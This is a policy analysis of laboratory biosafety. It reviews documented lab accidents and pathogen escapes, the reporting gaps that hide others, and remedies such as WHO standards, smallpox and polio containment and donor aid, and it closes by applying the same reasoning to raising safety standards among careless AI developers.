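If laboratory safety is strictly a weakest-link good and the scores are a good guide to how careful each country is, serious accidents should come from low-scoring countries and hardly ever from high-scoring ones. Under the independent-failure rule, a country with good laws and hundreds of laboratories could still have many accidents. The origins of the 1977 influenza pandemic and of COVID-19 are disputed, so neither can be used as evidence for or against the weakest-link prediction.

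Nine documented accidents, from 1978 to 2019, make a first test.

Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in 1978 while working at Birmingham Medical School in the UK. Williams, Lewis and colleagues write that it is still uncertain how the virus reached her.

The deadliest of the nine happened a year later at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that produced anthrax. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, report that staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, later researchers counted at least 68, and witnesses claimed about 105. Workers at the plant had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

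SARS escaped from laboratories in three cities within a year of the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a graduate student working with West Nile virus in a level-3 laboratory caught it in August 2003 because the samples were contaminated with SARS. Investigators found poor records, faulty or missing equipment and inadequate training. None of the student's 84 contacts became infected.

The escape in Taipei that December came from a level-4 laboratory, the most secure kind. A military scientist found a leaking bag of waste. He was in a hurry to travel, so he cleaned up the spill poorly and without the right protective equipment. He then flew to a conference in Singapore while infected. World Health Organization investigators counted 74 contacts in quarantine. They also found that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents and that staff worked 12- to 14-hour shifts.

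The Beijing outbreak in spring 2004 was worse, because the virus spread outside the laboratory. Four people at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS separately. One was a student who didn't work with the virus or in the level-3 laboratory, and nobody knows exactly how she was exposed. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Official reports suggest that two of the other laboratory infections came from a sample in which a researcher had failed to kill the virus properly. In all, 11 people caught SARS and officials quarantined 747.

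Foot-and-mouth disease rarely makes people ill, but it spreads quickly among farm animals. In 2007 it escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England that housed a government-authorised research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial. A damaged pipe leaked contaminated waste water into the ground, and construction vehicles carried the mud to nearby roads and farms. People at the site had long known about the damage to the pipes but had not fixed it. The virus infected 278 animals, and officials culled 1,578. Dhawan and colleagues put the losses at £200 million, while Williams, Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate of £47 million.

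In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly and may have exposed colleagues to them. Nobody became ill. The same year, another CDC laboratory accidentally mixed a dangerous strain of bird flu into a harmless one and sent the contaminated sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the mistake was discovered only after the sample arrived.

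The largest accident by number of infections was at a state-owned factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people can catch from livestock. In the summer of 2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, so the gas leaving its fermentation tanks still contained live bacteria. The wind carried them to a veterinary institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. By the end of November 2020, officials had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections. They reported no deaths.

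Eight of the nine accidents happened in places that scored 18 or 19 for biosafety in 2023. The ninth happened in Sverdlovsk, and Russia's score of 15 is still in the top band.

### What the reviews of infections and escapes add

Famous accidents are a poor sample because people remember those with dramatic consequences or good documentation. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They found reports of 16 escapes: seven in the United States, two each in Britain and China, and one each in Singapore, Taiwan, India, Belgium and the Netherlands. Thirteen of the 16 were in places that scored 18 or 19. India scored 5, and Belgium and the Netherlands have no score.

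The total depends on what counts as one escape. Blacksell and colleagues treat the Beijing outbreak as a single event, while Dhawan and colleagues count four escapes there. Counting all four would put 16 of 19 escapes in places that scored 18 or 19, so the choice makes little difference.

Blacksell and colleagues also found 309 infections among people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal. Most had little to do with high containment, since about four-fifths involved pathogens that rarely cause serious disease in people. A single outbreak of *Salmonella* among American students and laboratory workers accounted for 109 of the infections. Only three infections involved pathogens in the most dangerous group. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved pathogens in the second most dangerous group.

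A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted many more infections, with 712 between 2000 and 2024, including 276 in research laboratories and 227 in clinical ones. The three extra years are unlikely to explain much of the increase, so the earlier total was probably too low.

The raw numbers plainly don't fit a strict weakest-link rule at the level of countries. But they could be misleading in several ways.

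### More laboratories, more chances of an accident

A country with no high-containment laboratories can't have an accident in one, however weak its biosafety laws are. In 2023, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines were still planning their first level-4 laboratories, and Côte d'Ivoire was still building one. Of the 51 level-4 laboratories operating that year, only three were in countries with a biosafety score below 10, two in India and one in Gabon.

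Suppose each of the three level 4 laboratories in low-scoring countries is five times as likely to have an accident as each of the 48 elsewhere. The three would account for only 24% of all accidents at level 4. Each would have to be 16 times as likely to have one for the three to account for half. The lack of known accidents in low-scoring countries is therefore compatible with very bad practice there.

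The United States has also had about as many escapes as its number of laboratories would suggest. It has 47% of the world's level-3 laboratories in the mapping study and 44% of the escapes in Blacksell and colleagues' review. This comparison is rough, since the laboratories vary in size and four of the 16 escapes were from vaccine factories. But it gives no reason to think that American laboratories are unusually dangerous, even though the country has more known escapes than any other.

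The amount of pathogen matters as well as the number of laboratories. At Pirbright, Merial was using 10,000 litres of the escaped strain, while the research institute used tiny quantities, but investigators couldn't establish which was responsible. Of the nine accidents, Sverdlovsk had the most deaths and Lanzhou the most infections, and both sites grew bacteria in bulk. A research laboratory that made the same mistakes with a small sample would probably have harmed far fewer people, unless the pathogen could spread from person to person, as SARS did in Beijing.

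Even skilled people make mistakes if they do enough work. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which people made 1 to 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. At those rates, the most careful person would make as many errors as the least careful if they did 26 times as many steps.

### Accidents that never become public

The countries with the most reported accidents are often those that report most openly. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 cases, some deliberate, in which people or animals were exposed to especially dangerous pathogens. Most were in the United States. Manheim and Lewis explain that people keep accidents quiet because a worker may be blamed, a laboratory may lose funding, or a government may be embarrassed. They think their list undercounts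 cases in the United States and could undercount those in other countries by much more.

A government can hide even a very deadly accident for years, as happened after Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, altered medical records and refused to let independent scientists investigate. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. A Russian president admitted the truth only after 13 years. If a smaller accident of the same kind had happened in a remote town, researchers might still know nothing about it.

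Williams, Lewis and colleagues point out that the surviving evidence overrepresents accidents of middling severity. A trivial infection may go unnoticed, while people who cause a major outbreak have a strong reason to conceal it. It also overrepresents infections that the victim couldn't plausibly have caught elsewhere. When a worker at a British medical school caught smallpox in 1978, the source was fairly obvious. A laboratory worker who catches tuberculosis in a city where it is common may never learn whether it came from the laboratory. This uncertainty probably hides more accidents in poorer countries, where more of the diseases that laboratories study also circulate outside them.

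Blacksell and colleagues found only five laboratory infections in Africa over more than 20 years, all of them in South Africa. South Africa's biosafety score is 16, while Gabon and Côte d'Ivoire each score 3, so it seems far more likely that other African countries had unpublished infections than that they had none. The review also covered only articles in English, Chinese and German, so it could easily have missed an accident described only in French, Arabic or Russian.

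Published reports are incomplete even in countries that take reporting seriously. Blacksell and colleagues found three laboratory infections in Canada between 2000 and 2021, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in the last six of those years alone. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. Canada has full marks for biosafety, yet someone who compared only its nine infections with another country's report of none might wrongly conclude that the other country was more careful.

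In the United States, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven described infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. Most of the 639 were presumably minor, but they show that published reviews include only a small share of what goes wrong. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

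Reporting is stricter for animal diseases. Members of the World Organisation for Animal Health must report a case of foot-and-mouth disease within 24 hours of confirming it, and a country that delays risks an immediate trade ban. This may partly explain why the Pirbright escape is so well documented. It also means that Britain's two escapes in the review may reflect its reporting more than the safety of its laboratories.

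Underreporting could greatly change the comparison between countries. If every American escape became public but only half of those elsewhere did, the true numbers would be seven in the United States and 18 in the rest of the world. Using the mapping study's count of level-3 laboratories, a laboratory outside the United States would then be more than twice as likely to have had an escape as an American one. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the record is consistent with a large difference in safety between countries.

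### Good rules and bad practice

High scores don't guarantee that people follow the rules. China's 18 points include one for rules on decontamination, yet the Lanzhou factory infected thousands of people because it didn't decontaminate its waste gas properly. At Pirbright, the problem was an unrepaired pipe. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections they found to procedural errors, such as poor training, the wrong protective equipment or careless handling of samples.

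The scores also came long after most of the accidents. King's College London published them in 2023, 45 years after the smallpox death in Birmingham and nearly 20 years after SARS escaped in Beijing. China issued national regulations on laboratory biosafety in 2004, the same year as the Beijing outbreak, so China's high score can't show that its laboratories had strict rules when SARS escaped. Some places may score well now because an accident led them to improve their laws.

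This objection is much weaker for the accidents in 2014 and 2019. The American failures with anthrax and bird flu happened at a leading public health agency, in a country with long experience of high-containment work. The Lanzhou leak happened 15 years after China issued its regulations. There are only a few such cases, but they are better evidence that serious mistakes can happen under extensive written rules. A proper test would score countries first, then record their accidents over the next decade under the same reporting requirements.

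### The weakest laboratory may be in a careful country

National scores can also hide large differences between laboratories in the same country. The student in Singapore worked in a laboratory with missing equipment and bad records, and the scientist in Taipei worked in one with no procedure for reporting incidents. If these were among the worst laboratories in otherwise careful places, the accidents could fit the claim that the least careful laboratories set the risk, even though they contradict the same claim about countries.

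The investigations can't show whether the worst laboratories cause most of the accidents, because investigators looked for faults only after something had gone wrong. Inspectors might have found equally bad records and untrained students at dozens of laboratories that never had an escape. To find out, researchers would have to inspect all the laboratories, including those with no recorded accidents, and compare the results. Koblentz reports that 20 countries with working level-4 laboratories submit annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but only nine make them public. Outsiders therefore lack even basic information about many of these laboratories.

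What happened after an escape does count against the strict weakest-link rule, under which nothing that anyone else does can help. In Beijing, quarantine and isolation probably stopped the outbreak from spreading further. In Singapore, officials put 25 of the infected student's contacts under home quarantine. Good hospitals and health officials can thus make up for some of a laboratory's carelessness.

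The harm from these nine accidents also stayed fairly local. Most of the people who caught anthrax in Sverdlovsk lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, and the Lanzhou bacteria infected people downwind of the factory. No pandemic since 2000 has been traced without dispute to a single laboratory accident. Such a pandemic could still happen, and it might do more damage than every known escape combined. Sixteen mostly small escapes are very little evidence about where it would start, so they are not a reason to worry less about a careless laboratory working with a highly contagious virus.

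### Where the new laboratories are going

As laboratories spread to new countries, past accidents may become a worse guide to future ones. Nine countries have announced plans for 12 new level-4 laboratories since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and five of those countries have never had one. India alone plans four. King's College London also rated how well each of the 27 countries is governed relative to the others. Of the 51 operating laboratories, 12 were in countries in the lower half of that scale, compared with 10 of the 18 planned or under construction.

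If all the laboratories in the 2023 count open, ten of the 69 will be in countries with biosafety scores below 10, up from three. Assuming again that each of these is five times as likely to have an accident as a laboratory elsewhere, their share of all level 4 accidents would rise from 24% to 46%, even if every laboratory stayed as careful as before. The least careful countries would matter much more than they have so far because they would have more of the laboratories, just as careless AI developers matter more once their models become capable.

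That outcome can still be avoided, because most of these laboratories didn't yet exist in 2023. King's College London says their governments still have time to bring their laws up to international standards before the work begins. Laws wouldn't help much without enforcement, as the factory in Lanzhou showed, so the new laboratories will also need trained staff, money for maintenance and regular pipe inspections.

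## What followed in biosafety: standards, inspection and capacity-building

Governments and international bodies have tried to make dangerous laboratories safer in three main ways: writing minimum standards for every laboratory, gathering the most feared viruses into a few sites and inspecting those sites, and paying for training and equipment in countries that couldn't afford them. Standards are easy to write but hard to enforce. Cutting the number of sites has the best record so far, although it suits only pathogens that few laboratories need. Aid can reach the laboratories that most need help, but donors tend to count people trained and equipment bought, which doesn't show whether accidents have become rarer.

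### WHO's manual and the ISO standard

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983. Early editions sorted pathogens into four risk groups, and laboratories often assumed that each group needed the biosafety level with the same number. Under the fourth edition, published in 2020, a laboratory should start from the work it plans to do and assess how likely an infection or escape is and how bad it would be. A quick test for tuberculosis may therefore need fewer precautions than growing large amounts of the bacterium that causes it.

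A risk-based rule can let a poor country run a safe diagnostic laboratory instead of a level-3 laboratory it can't afford. But such a rule is harder to check. An inspector can easily see whether a laboratory has an airlock, but has to judge whether its precautions fit its risks. The least competent laboratories are also the most likely to misjudge those risks. And there is no single level for everyone to aim at. That may matter, because weakest-link groups in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment almost always failed when nobody knew exactly how much effort was enough.

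WHO released a smartphone app in March 2024 to make risk assessment easier. According to WHO's *Progress reports*, people had downloaded about 350,000 copies of the manual's fourth edition by January 2025. The downloads show a lot of interest, but not whether laboratories follow the manual.

A separate set of standards covers laboratory management. In 2008 a workshop of the European Committee for Standardization agreed on CWA 15793. A workshop agreement has less standing than a full standard and lapses after a few years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a full international standard, ISO 35001, in 2019. It requires managers to identify hazards, make somebody responsible for each, train staff, investigate incidents, audit the results and correct what they find, rather than specifying equipment such as filters. These requirements are aimed at failures like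 the unrepaired pipe at Pirbright.

ISO 35001 is voluntary, and ISO leaves certification to outside auditors, whom the laboratory usually chooses and pays. The laboratories that adopt the standard are probably the better-run ones, so it may help the worst-run laboratories least. This would also make the standard hard to evaluate, because even if certified laboratories had fewer accidents, they might have had fewer without it.

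### What the World Health Assembly agreed

The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, passed its first resolution on laboratory biosafety in 2005, after the SARS infections in Asian laboratories. In May 2024 it adopted another by consensus, on "laboratory biological risk management", which covers theft and misuse as well as accidents. WHO attributes the need for the new resolution to gene editing and the spread of new laboratories in low- and middle-income countries, rather than to any one accident.

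The resolution asks a lot of governments but leaves them free to decide how much to do. The text that the Executive Board of WHO (2024) recommended to the Assembly asks countries to strengthen laws, training and oversight "in accordance with national context and priorities". WHO gives technical help only to countries that request it, and a country that does nothing faces no penalty. The most promising part asks WHO to bring countries together to propose common baselines for assessing laboratories and reporting incidents. Outsiders could then at last compare accident rates between countries.

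WHO estimated in *Financial and administrative implications for the Secretariat of decisions proposed for adoption* (2024) that its own work on the resolution would cost $33.59 million over six years, about 72% of it for staff. The budget for activities in WHO's African region is $1.24 million for the whole period, or about $4,400 a year for each of the region's 47 countries. That might pay for a short training course, but not for a laboratory's maintenance. In January 2024, WHO had yet to find $7.68 million of the $9.17 million it needed for the first two years. It was discussing a further $9.8 million with one donor.

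When WHO later asked its members what stood in the way, they named a shortage of resources in poorer countries, a lack of harmonised standards, weak national regulation and a lack of trained people. New standards would help with only one of these four obstacles. In September 2025, the WHO Regional Committee for the Eastern Mediterranean's draft resolution *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* still described many countries in the region as having no comprehensive regulation, and cited too little data on what the region's laboratories do.

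### Comparing rules without comparing practice

By early 2026 many large countries had extensive written guidance. In *Comparing the U.S. and Selected G20 Members* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, selected ten practices from American laboratory guidance, including assessing risks before a project starts, training staff, keeping an inventory and planning for emergencies. GAO looked for similar language in the public documents of ten other G20 members. The table shows its results alongside the earlier biosafety scores from King's College London.

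| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable | King's biosafety score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 | – |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 | – |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 | – |
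| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

The two comparisons disagree about India and Australia because they count different things. King's College London gave points only for laws, while GAO also counted guidelines, of which India has many. GAO also measured how closely a country's documents resemble American ones, but warns that a closer resemblance doesn't make them better or worse. Japan got no credit because the general documents GAO found there cover only genetically modified organisms, although Japanese officials said that research institutes take them into account for other work. Two Japanese universities have also written their own safety manuals.

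GAO found less agreement on extra precautions for the most dangerous pathogens and experiments. It looked for nine sets of these precautions, and only Canada (seven), China (six) and Australia (six) had comparable language for most of them. Some countries may keep documents on these precautions secret.

GAO did not assess whether anyone implements or enforces the rules, so its report can't show that laboratories in China are safer than those in Japan, or even more closely supervised. The report is useful for finding gaps in the written rules, such as the African Union's lack of emergency-response guidance comparable to that of the United States.

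### How American rules get their force

American rules vary greatly in how binding they are. The main biosafety handbook, which GAO used for its ten components, is only advice. Separate guidelines on genetic engineering are compulsory for any institution that receives National Institutes of Health (NIH) money for such research. The strictest rules apply to "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who works with these must register with the government, pass a security check and keep an exact inventory. The laboratory must have an annual inspection, federal inspectors may arrive without warning, and breaking the rules carries legal penalties. The United States therefore has an enforceable minimum standard only for a short list of pathogens and toxins.

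The US government has had more trouble regulating experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at the CDC, the White House paused new federal funding for some such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for federally funded work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect a year later.

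On 5 May 2025, just before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In February 2026, GAO still described the 2017 review as the one that applies to federally funded work, and it compared other countries' rules with American policies from 2012 and 2014.

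Withholding money works quickly on scientists who depend on it. It has no effect on privately funded laboratories, so the 2025 order called for a separate strategy for research without federal funds. Frequent policy changes also make it hard for universities to train staff, because the rules may be gone within a year.

### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

Another remedy is to have fewer laboratories that could fail, and smallpox is the best example. In the mid-1970s, with the disease almost gone, nobody knew how many laboratories held the virus. WHO wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and searched the scientific literature for others. It found 75 with stocks. Many kept a sample only to compare with suspicious specimens, and their staff hadn't thought to destroy it.

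In May 1976 the World Health Assembly urged laboratories that didn't need the smallpox virus to get rid of it. The directors of 57 laboratories agreed to destroy their stocks or transfer them to another one. By April 1979 only eight laboratories still had the virus, and by the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two places, the CDC in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. The Russian stocks are now at a centre called VECTOR, near Novosibirsk.

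The smallpox death in Birmingham in 1978 sped up the reduction in the number of laboratories holding the virus but didn't start it. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Key points and Frequently asked questions on containment* (2025) describes the Birmingham release as the trigger for the reduction to two repositories, but most laboratories had already agreed to give up the virus by then. The release changed the attitude to the few that remained. WHO called in experts to decide whether anyone still needed to do research with the virus, and met the remaining laboratories and their governments to review safety.

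Closing sites can reduce risk far more than improving them. If each of 75 laboratories has an independent 1% chance of an escape each year, the annual chance of at least one escape is 53%. Halving the risk at every laboratory would cut that to 31%, while closing all but two, without making those two any safer, would cut it to 2%. The closures also remove the least careful laboratories without anyone having to identify them.

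This worked for smallpox partly because hospitals and laboratories lost little by giving up the virus. Once the disease was gone, hospitals had no smallpox patients to diagnose, and laboratories that still valued their samples could send them to a repository. The same demand would make no sense for tuberculosis, because hospitals need to handle the bacterium to test for it properly.

Two sites are also few enough to inspect well. Since 2007 WHO has had a mandate to send independent experts to both repositories every two years, which averages one inspection a year, and each typically lasts about a week. Inspecting all 3,515 level-3 laboratories in the mapping study equally often would take nearly 1,760 inspections a year in 149 countries, many of which would have to agree to let the inspectors in. Enforcing a minimum standard everywhere would take an effort of this kind.

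Eradication also makes an escape harder to hide, because a new case of smallpox would immediately suggest that the virus came from a laboratory or an old stock. The two governments therefore know they would be the first suspects.

### What the inspections can and can't do

Even with only two sites to inspect, WHO hasn't kept to its timetable. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no inspection at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap more than twice the required interval. The pandemic covered much of that time, but the CDC also had two gaps of about three years before COVID-19, from 2009 to 2012 and from 2012 to 2015.

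The arrangement has nonetheless survived serious political strain. Inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine. WHO inspected the CDC repository from 27 April to 1 May 2026 (WHO, 2026), a few months after the US withdrawal from WHO took effect. Both governments evidently still see some benefit in allowing outside inspections, perhaps because each wants the other's stocks checked.

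Inspectors usually visit when a laboratory has been shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, which lets them enter rooms that are hard to reach while staff are using live virus. But they probably see little of how staff behave when handling the virus, and most known laboratory infections involved procedural errors, as described in the previous section.

Inspectors also cannot check stocks that nobody has declared. Even in the 1970s, several virologists honestly reported that they had no smallpox virus and later found some. Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn't have been* reports that in July 2014, government employees preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory found old vials of the virus in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. The United States had by then been one of the virus's two official guardians for three decades. If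 it could lose track of some vials, other countries may have too, and a government could much more easily hide a stock on purpose.

No one is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. This is the closest thing to outcome data for any of the remedies, but it is better evidence for having few sites than for inspecting them. Accidents at British laboratories led to two smallpox outbreaks between 1973 and 1978. Across about 75 laboratories, that suggests a risk of very roughly 0.5% per laboratory per year. At that rate, 75 laboratories would have had about 16 such accidents from 1984 to 2026, while two laboratories no safer than those of the 1970s would have had a 65% chance of having none. The record alone therefore can't prove that the two laboratories are safer, though they probably are much safer, given what the CDC and Moscow spent on new containment.

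### Polio and the countries that lag

Polio is the next, harder test of this approach. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have been eradicated, and the third still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Some factories need live virus to make vaccine, so limiting the virus to two sites isn't realistic for now. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) asks each country to keep the eradicated types only at certified sites with an essential purpose.

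Certification has three stages. A certificate of participation shows that a site has entered the process, an interim certificate shows that it has made substantial progress, and a full certificate shows that it complies with WHO's containment plan. A national authority oversees the audits, and a global commission of experts reviews the results and awards the full certificate.

The number of sites fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries by October 2025, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) lists 70 in 20 countries by 3 August 2026. Certification may have encouraged the decline, because a laboratory with little use for the virus can avoid an expensive audit by destroying its samples.

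Certification of the remaining sites is far behind schedule. All of them were supposed to have full certificates by the end of 2026, but in November 2025 only three did, in Belgium, Denmark and South Korea. GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification* then reported a burst of awards in a single quarter, and by August 2026 ten sites had full certificates. But at the rate of those nine months, certifying the other 60 would take more than six years.

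Most of the countries causing the delay are not poor. The United States has 22 sites and China and Russia have seven each, which together make up more than half the world's total. None of these 36 sites has a full certificate. In November 2025 the global commission was deeply concerned by how little it knew about containment at the American sites. It found that none of the Chinese sites had even a certificate of participation, and that Romania had no national authority to oversee its one site. Indonesia, meanwhile, now has a fully certified site.

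The United States and China are also among the highest scorers for biosafety laws, so their sites may be safe, but without the certificates outsiders have to trust that they are. International inspection still depends on consent, and a large country may find it easier than a small one to ignore a global commission. Smallpox inspections have gone better partly because there are so few sites, but also because the two governments with the virus had agreed to be inspected.

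Delays in polio containment matter more as time passes. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Modlin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eight decades of releases, after a spill at a Dutch vaccine factory breached containment in 2017. An escaped virus infects few people while most children still receive polio vaccine. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) expects releases to have worse consequences once countries stop using the oral vaccine, which it hopes will happen in 2031. GPEI is also short of money and expects budget cuts to limit its help with containment.

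### Paying for safety elsewhere

Most dangerous pathogens are too useful or too widespread to gather into a few sites, so laboratories that handle them unsafely need to improve. Many can't afford to, and richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for the improvements, just as the islanders gain from raising a neighbour's stretch of dike.

The first step is to find out what a country lacks. Since 2016 WHO has organised voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which a country assesses its own defences against disease and a team of foreign experts then reviews them. The country receives a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) on each of several dozen indicators, two of which concern biosafety and biosecurity. WHO reports that its monitoring, including these evaluations, has found significant gaps, especially where resources are short.

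These scores are a sensible guide to where money should go but a poor measure of whether the spending worked. One of the two indicators covers national systems, including laws, and the other covers training, so a government can raise its score by passing a law and running courses before any laboratory changes its practices. WHO also revised the scoring in 2018 and 2022, so a country's score can change between evaluations partly because the criteria changed.

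Several large programmes pay for improvements. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme began in 1991 as an American effort to secure Soviet weapons and later expanded to cover dangerous pathogens. In 2002 the G8 countries founded the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, aiming to raise up to $20 billion over ten years. The Global Health Security Agenda began in 2014 as a group of countries that help one another prepare for epidemics, and the United States promised it more than $1 billion.

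These sums are much larger than WHO's $33.59 million, but they were not spent only on laboratory safety. Much of the Global Partnership's early money went on dismantling Russian submarines and destroying chemical weapons. The American money for health security also covered vaccination, disease surveillance and emergency response. Without separate accounts for biosafety, nobody can work out how much it cost to make a laboratory safer, let alone to prevent an accident.

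The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), a public health agency of the African Union, launched a biosafety and biosecurity initiative in 2019 and gave it a strategic plan for 2021 to 2025. Its officials told GAO they were working on a successor. A regional body can write one model law for countries that would otherwise each need their own experts, which makes this part of the work close to a best-shot good. But in GAO's comparison, the African Union's documents fully matched only one of the ten American components. The African Union's 55 members also have to put any model into national law and pay for it themselves, whereas the European Union can bind its members with directives.

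### Equipment without upkeep, and new places to fail

Donors like to pay for buildings and equipment, which are visible and paid for only once, but a laboratory stays safe only if somebody keeps paying for upkeep. Staff handle dangerous samples in a safety cabinet, a ventilated box that draws air away from them and filters it. A technician has to test the airflow regularly and change the filters. If a country has nobody trained to do this, a donated cabinet may keep running for years after it has stopped protecting anyone, and staff who trust it may take more risks than they would at an open bench.

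High containment is difficult to maintain even for the richest institutions. When the CDC and the Moscow institute built new smallpox laboratories around 1980, construction and testing took more than three years, and both stopped all research with live smallpox virus in the meantime. Airflow is particularly hard to get right and keep right. The Soviet Union had plenty of engineers, but anthrax still leaked at Sverdlovsk because staff removed a filter and didn't replace it. Such failures can happen in many more ways in a country that depends on imported parts and a foreign contractor.

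Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a laboratory that costs $1 million a year to run, and covers the running costs for three years. Over 20 years, the host country has to pay $17 million, which is more than the donor's total contribution of $13 million. If it can't afford that, it might have been better off with a smaller laboratory and a longer grant.

Aid can even raise the risk by adding places where an accident could happen. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid for central laboratories with level-3 areas in Tbilisi, Georgia, and Almaty, Kazakhstan. The argument for them was that each country could bring together dangerous samples scattered among old Soviet institutes, much as WHO had done with smallpox.

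Whether a new laboratory makes a country safer depends on what happens at the old sites. If five institutes each have a 2% chance of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape is 9.6%. If a new laboratory with a 1% chance takes over all their dangerous work, that chance falls to 1%. If the institutes carry on and the new laboratory takes on additional projects, it rises to 10.5%. If the new laboratory's maintenance budget then runs out and its risk grows to 5%, the chance of at least one escape across all six sites reaches 14.1%. A donor can guard against this by making the closure of old collections a condition of the grant, and by funding upkeep before a second building.

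This sum leaves out some benefits of new high-containment laboratories. A country with a good laboratory can identify an outbreak in days instead of sending samples abroad, and a natural epidemic may well be a bigger danger than an escape. But these are reasons to build diagnostic capacity, which often doesn't need high containment under WHO's risk-based approach.

### Rules written after accidents

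Several of these remedies followed particular accidents, and they were often better suited to those accidents than to later ones. After a laboratory worker caught smallpox in London in 1973, British virologists drew up a safety code that called for protective cabinets, but the code was written for smallpox. The SARS infections led to the 2005 resolution, and the 2014 accidents led to the American pause in funding. That pause was an odd response, since the CDC's anthrax accident did not involve making a pathogen more dangerous.

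Nobody has good evidence of how many accidents the standards or the aid have prevented. This is partly because donors haven't looked, but also because serious escapes are so rare that even an excellent programme's effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a programme helps 50 laboratories for five years, and each would otherwise have a 1% chance of an escape per year. The chance of seeing no escapes at all would be 8% without the programme and 29% if the programme halved the risk. A donor who saw none couldn't be at all sure that the money had made the difference.

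Minor incidents are common enough to count, but better training also changes the share of them that staff report. If the same laboratories had 2,500 minor incidents in five years and staff reported a quarter of them, there would be 625 reports. If training halved the number of incidents and doubled the share reported, there would still be 625 reports, and the successful programme would appear to have had no effect.

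Direct tests avoid both problems. An inspector can measure the airflow in a cabinet, check whether samples that staff believe are inactivated still contain live bacteria, or watch how a team handles a practice spill. A donor that ran these tests before and after helping a laboratory, and over the same period at laboratories still waiting for help, could learn within a year or two whether its help improved safety, which thousands of training certificates have never shown.

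## What could raise the least careful AI developer's standards

Each of the three biosafety remedies has a counterpart for AI. Governments can set a minimum standard for developers, limit who trains the strongest models, or give less careful developers tools and training. The best remedy depends on why a developer is careless.

### Means, motive and legal duty

A careless AI company may lack a motive to improve, because tests and safeguards delay its products and most of the losses from a disaster would fall on other people. It may also have no legal duty to do more. It is less likely to lack resources, since training a model near the frontier takes so much money and expertise that a company able to do it can usually afford to test the model too. A badly run laboratory, by contrast, often lacks money, equipment or trained staff, and would be safer if someone funded it.

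Free help achieves little at a company with no motive to use it, but it can make a legal duty more effective. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $5 million a year and save it $1 million in expected losses. Free software and training that cut the cost to $2 million still wouldn't persuade the company to use it. If the company also faced a 50% chance of a $3 million fine for going without the safeguard, the safeguard would be worth $2.5 million to it, which is more than the reduced cost but less than the full one. The company would then adopt the safeguard only if it got the help and faced the fine.

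Help with safety matters most for small developers, universities and companies that adapt other people's models. A company with ten staff probably can't design a good test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, but it could run someone else's. Companies that host open-weight models would benefit from ready-made misuse filters, but the filters would need upkeep because attackers keep looking for ways past them.

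Trained people are harder to share. In its guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects that few auditors will qualify at first to do the safety audits required by a new Illinois law. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

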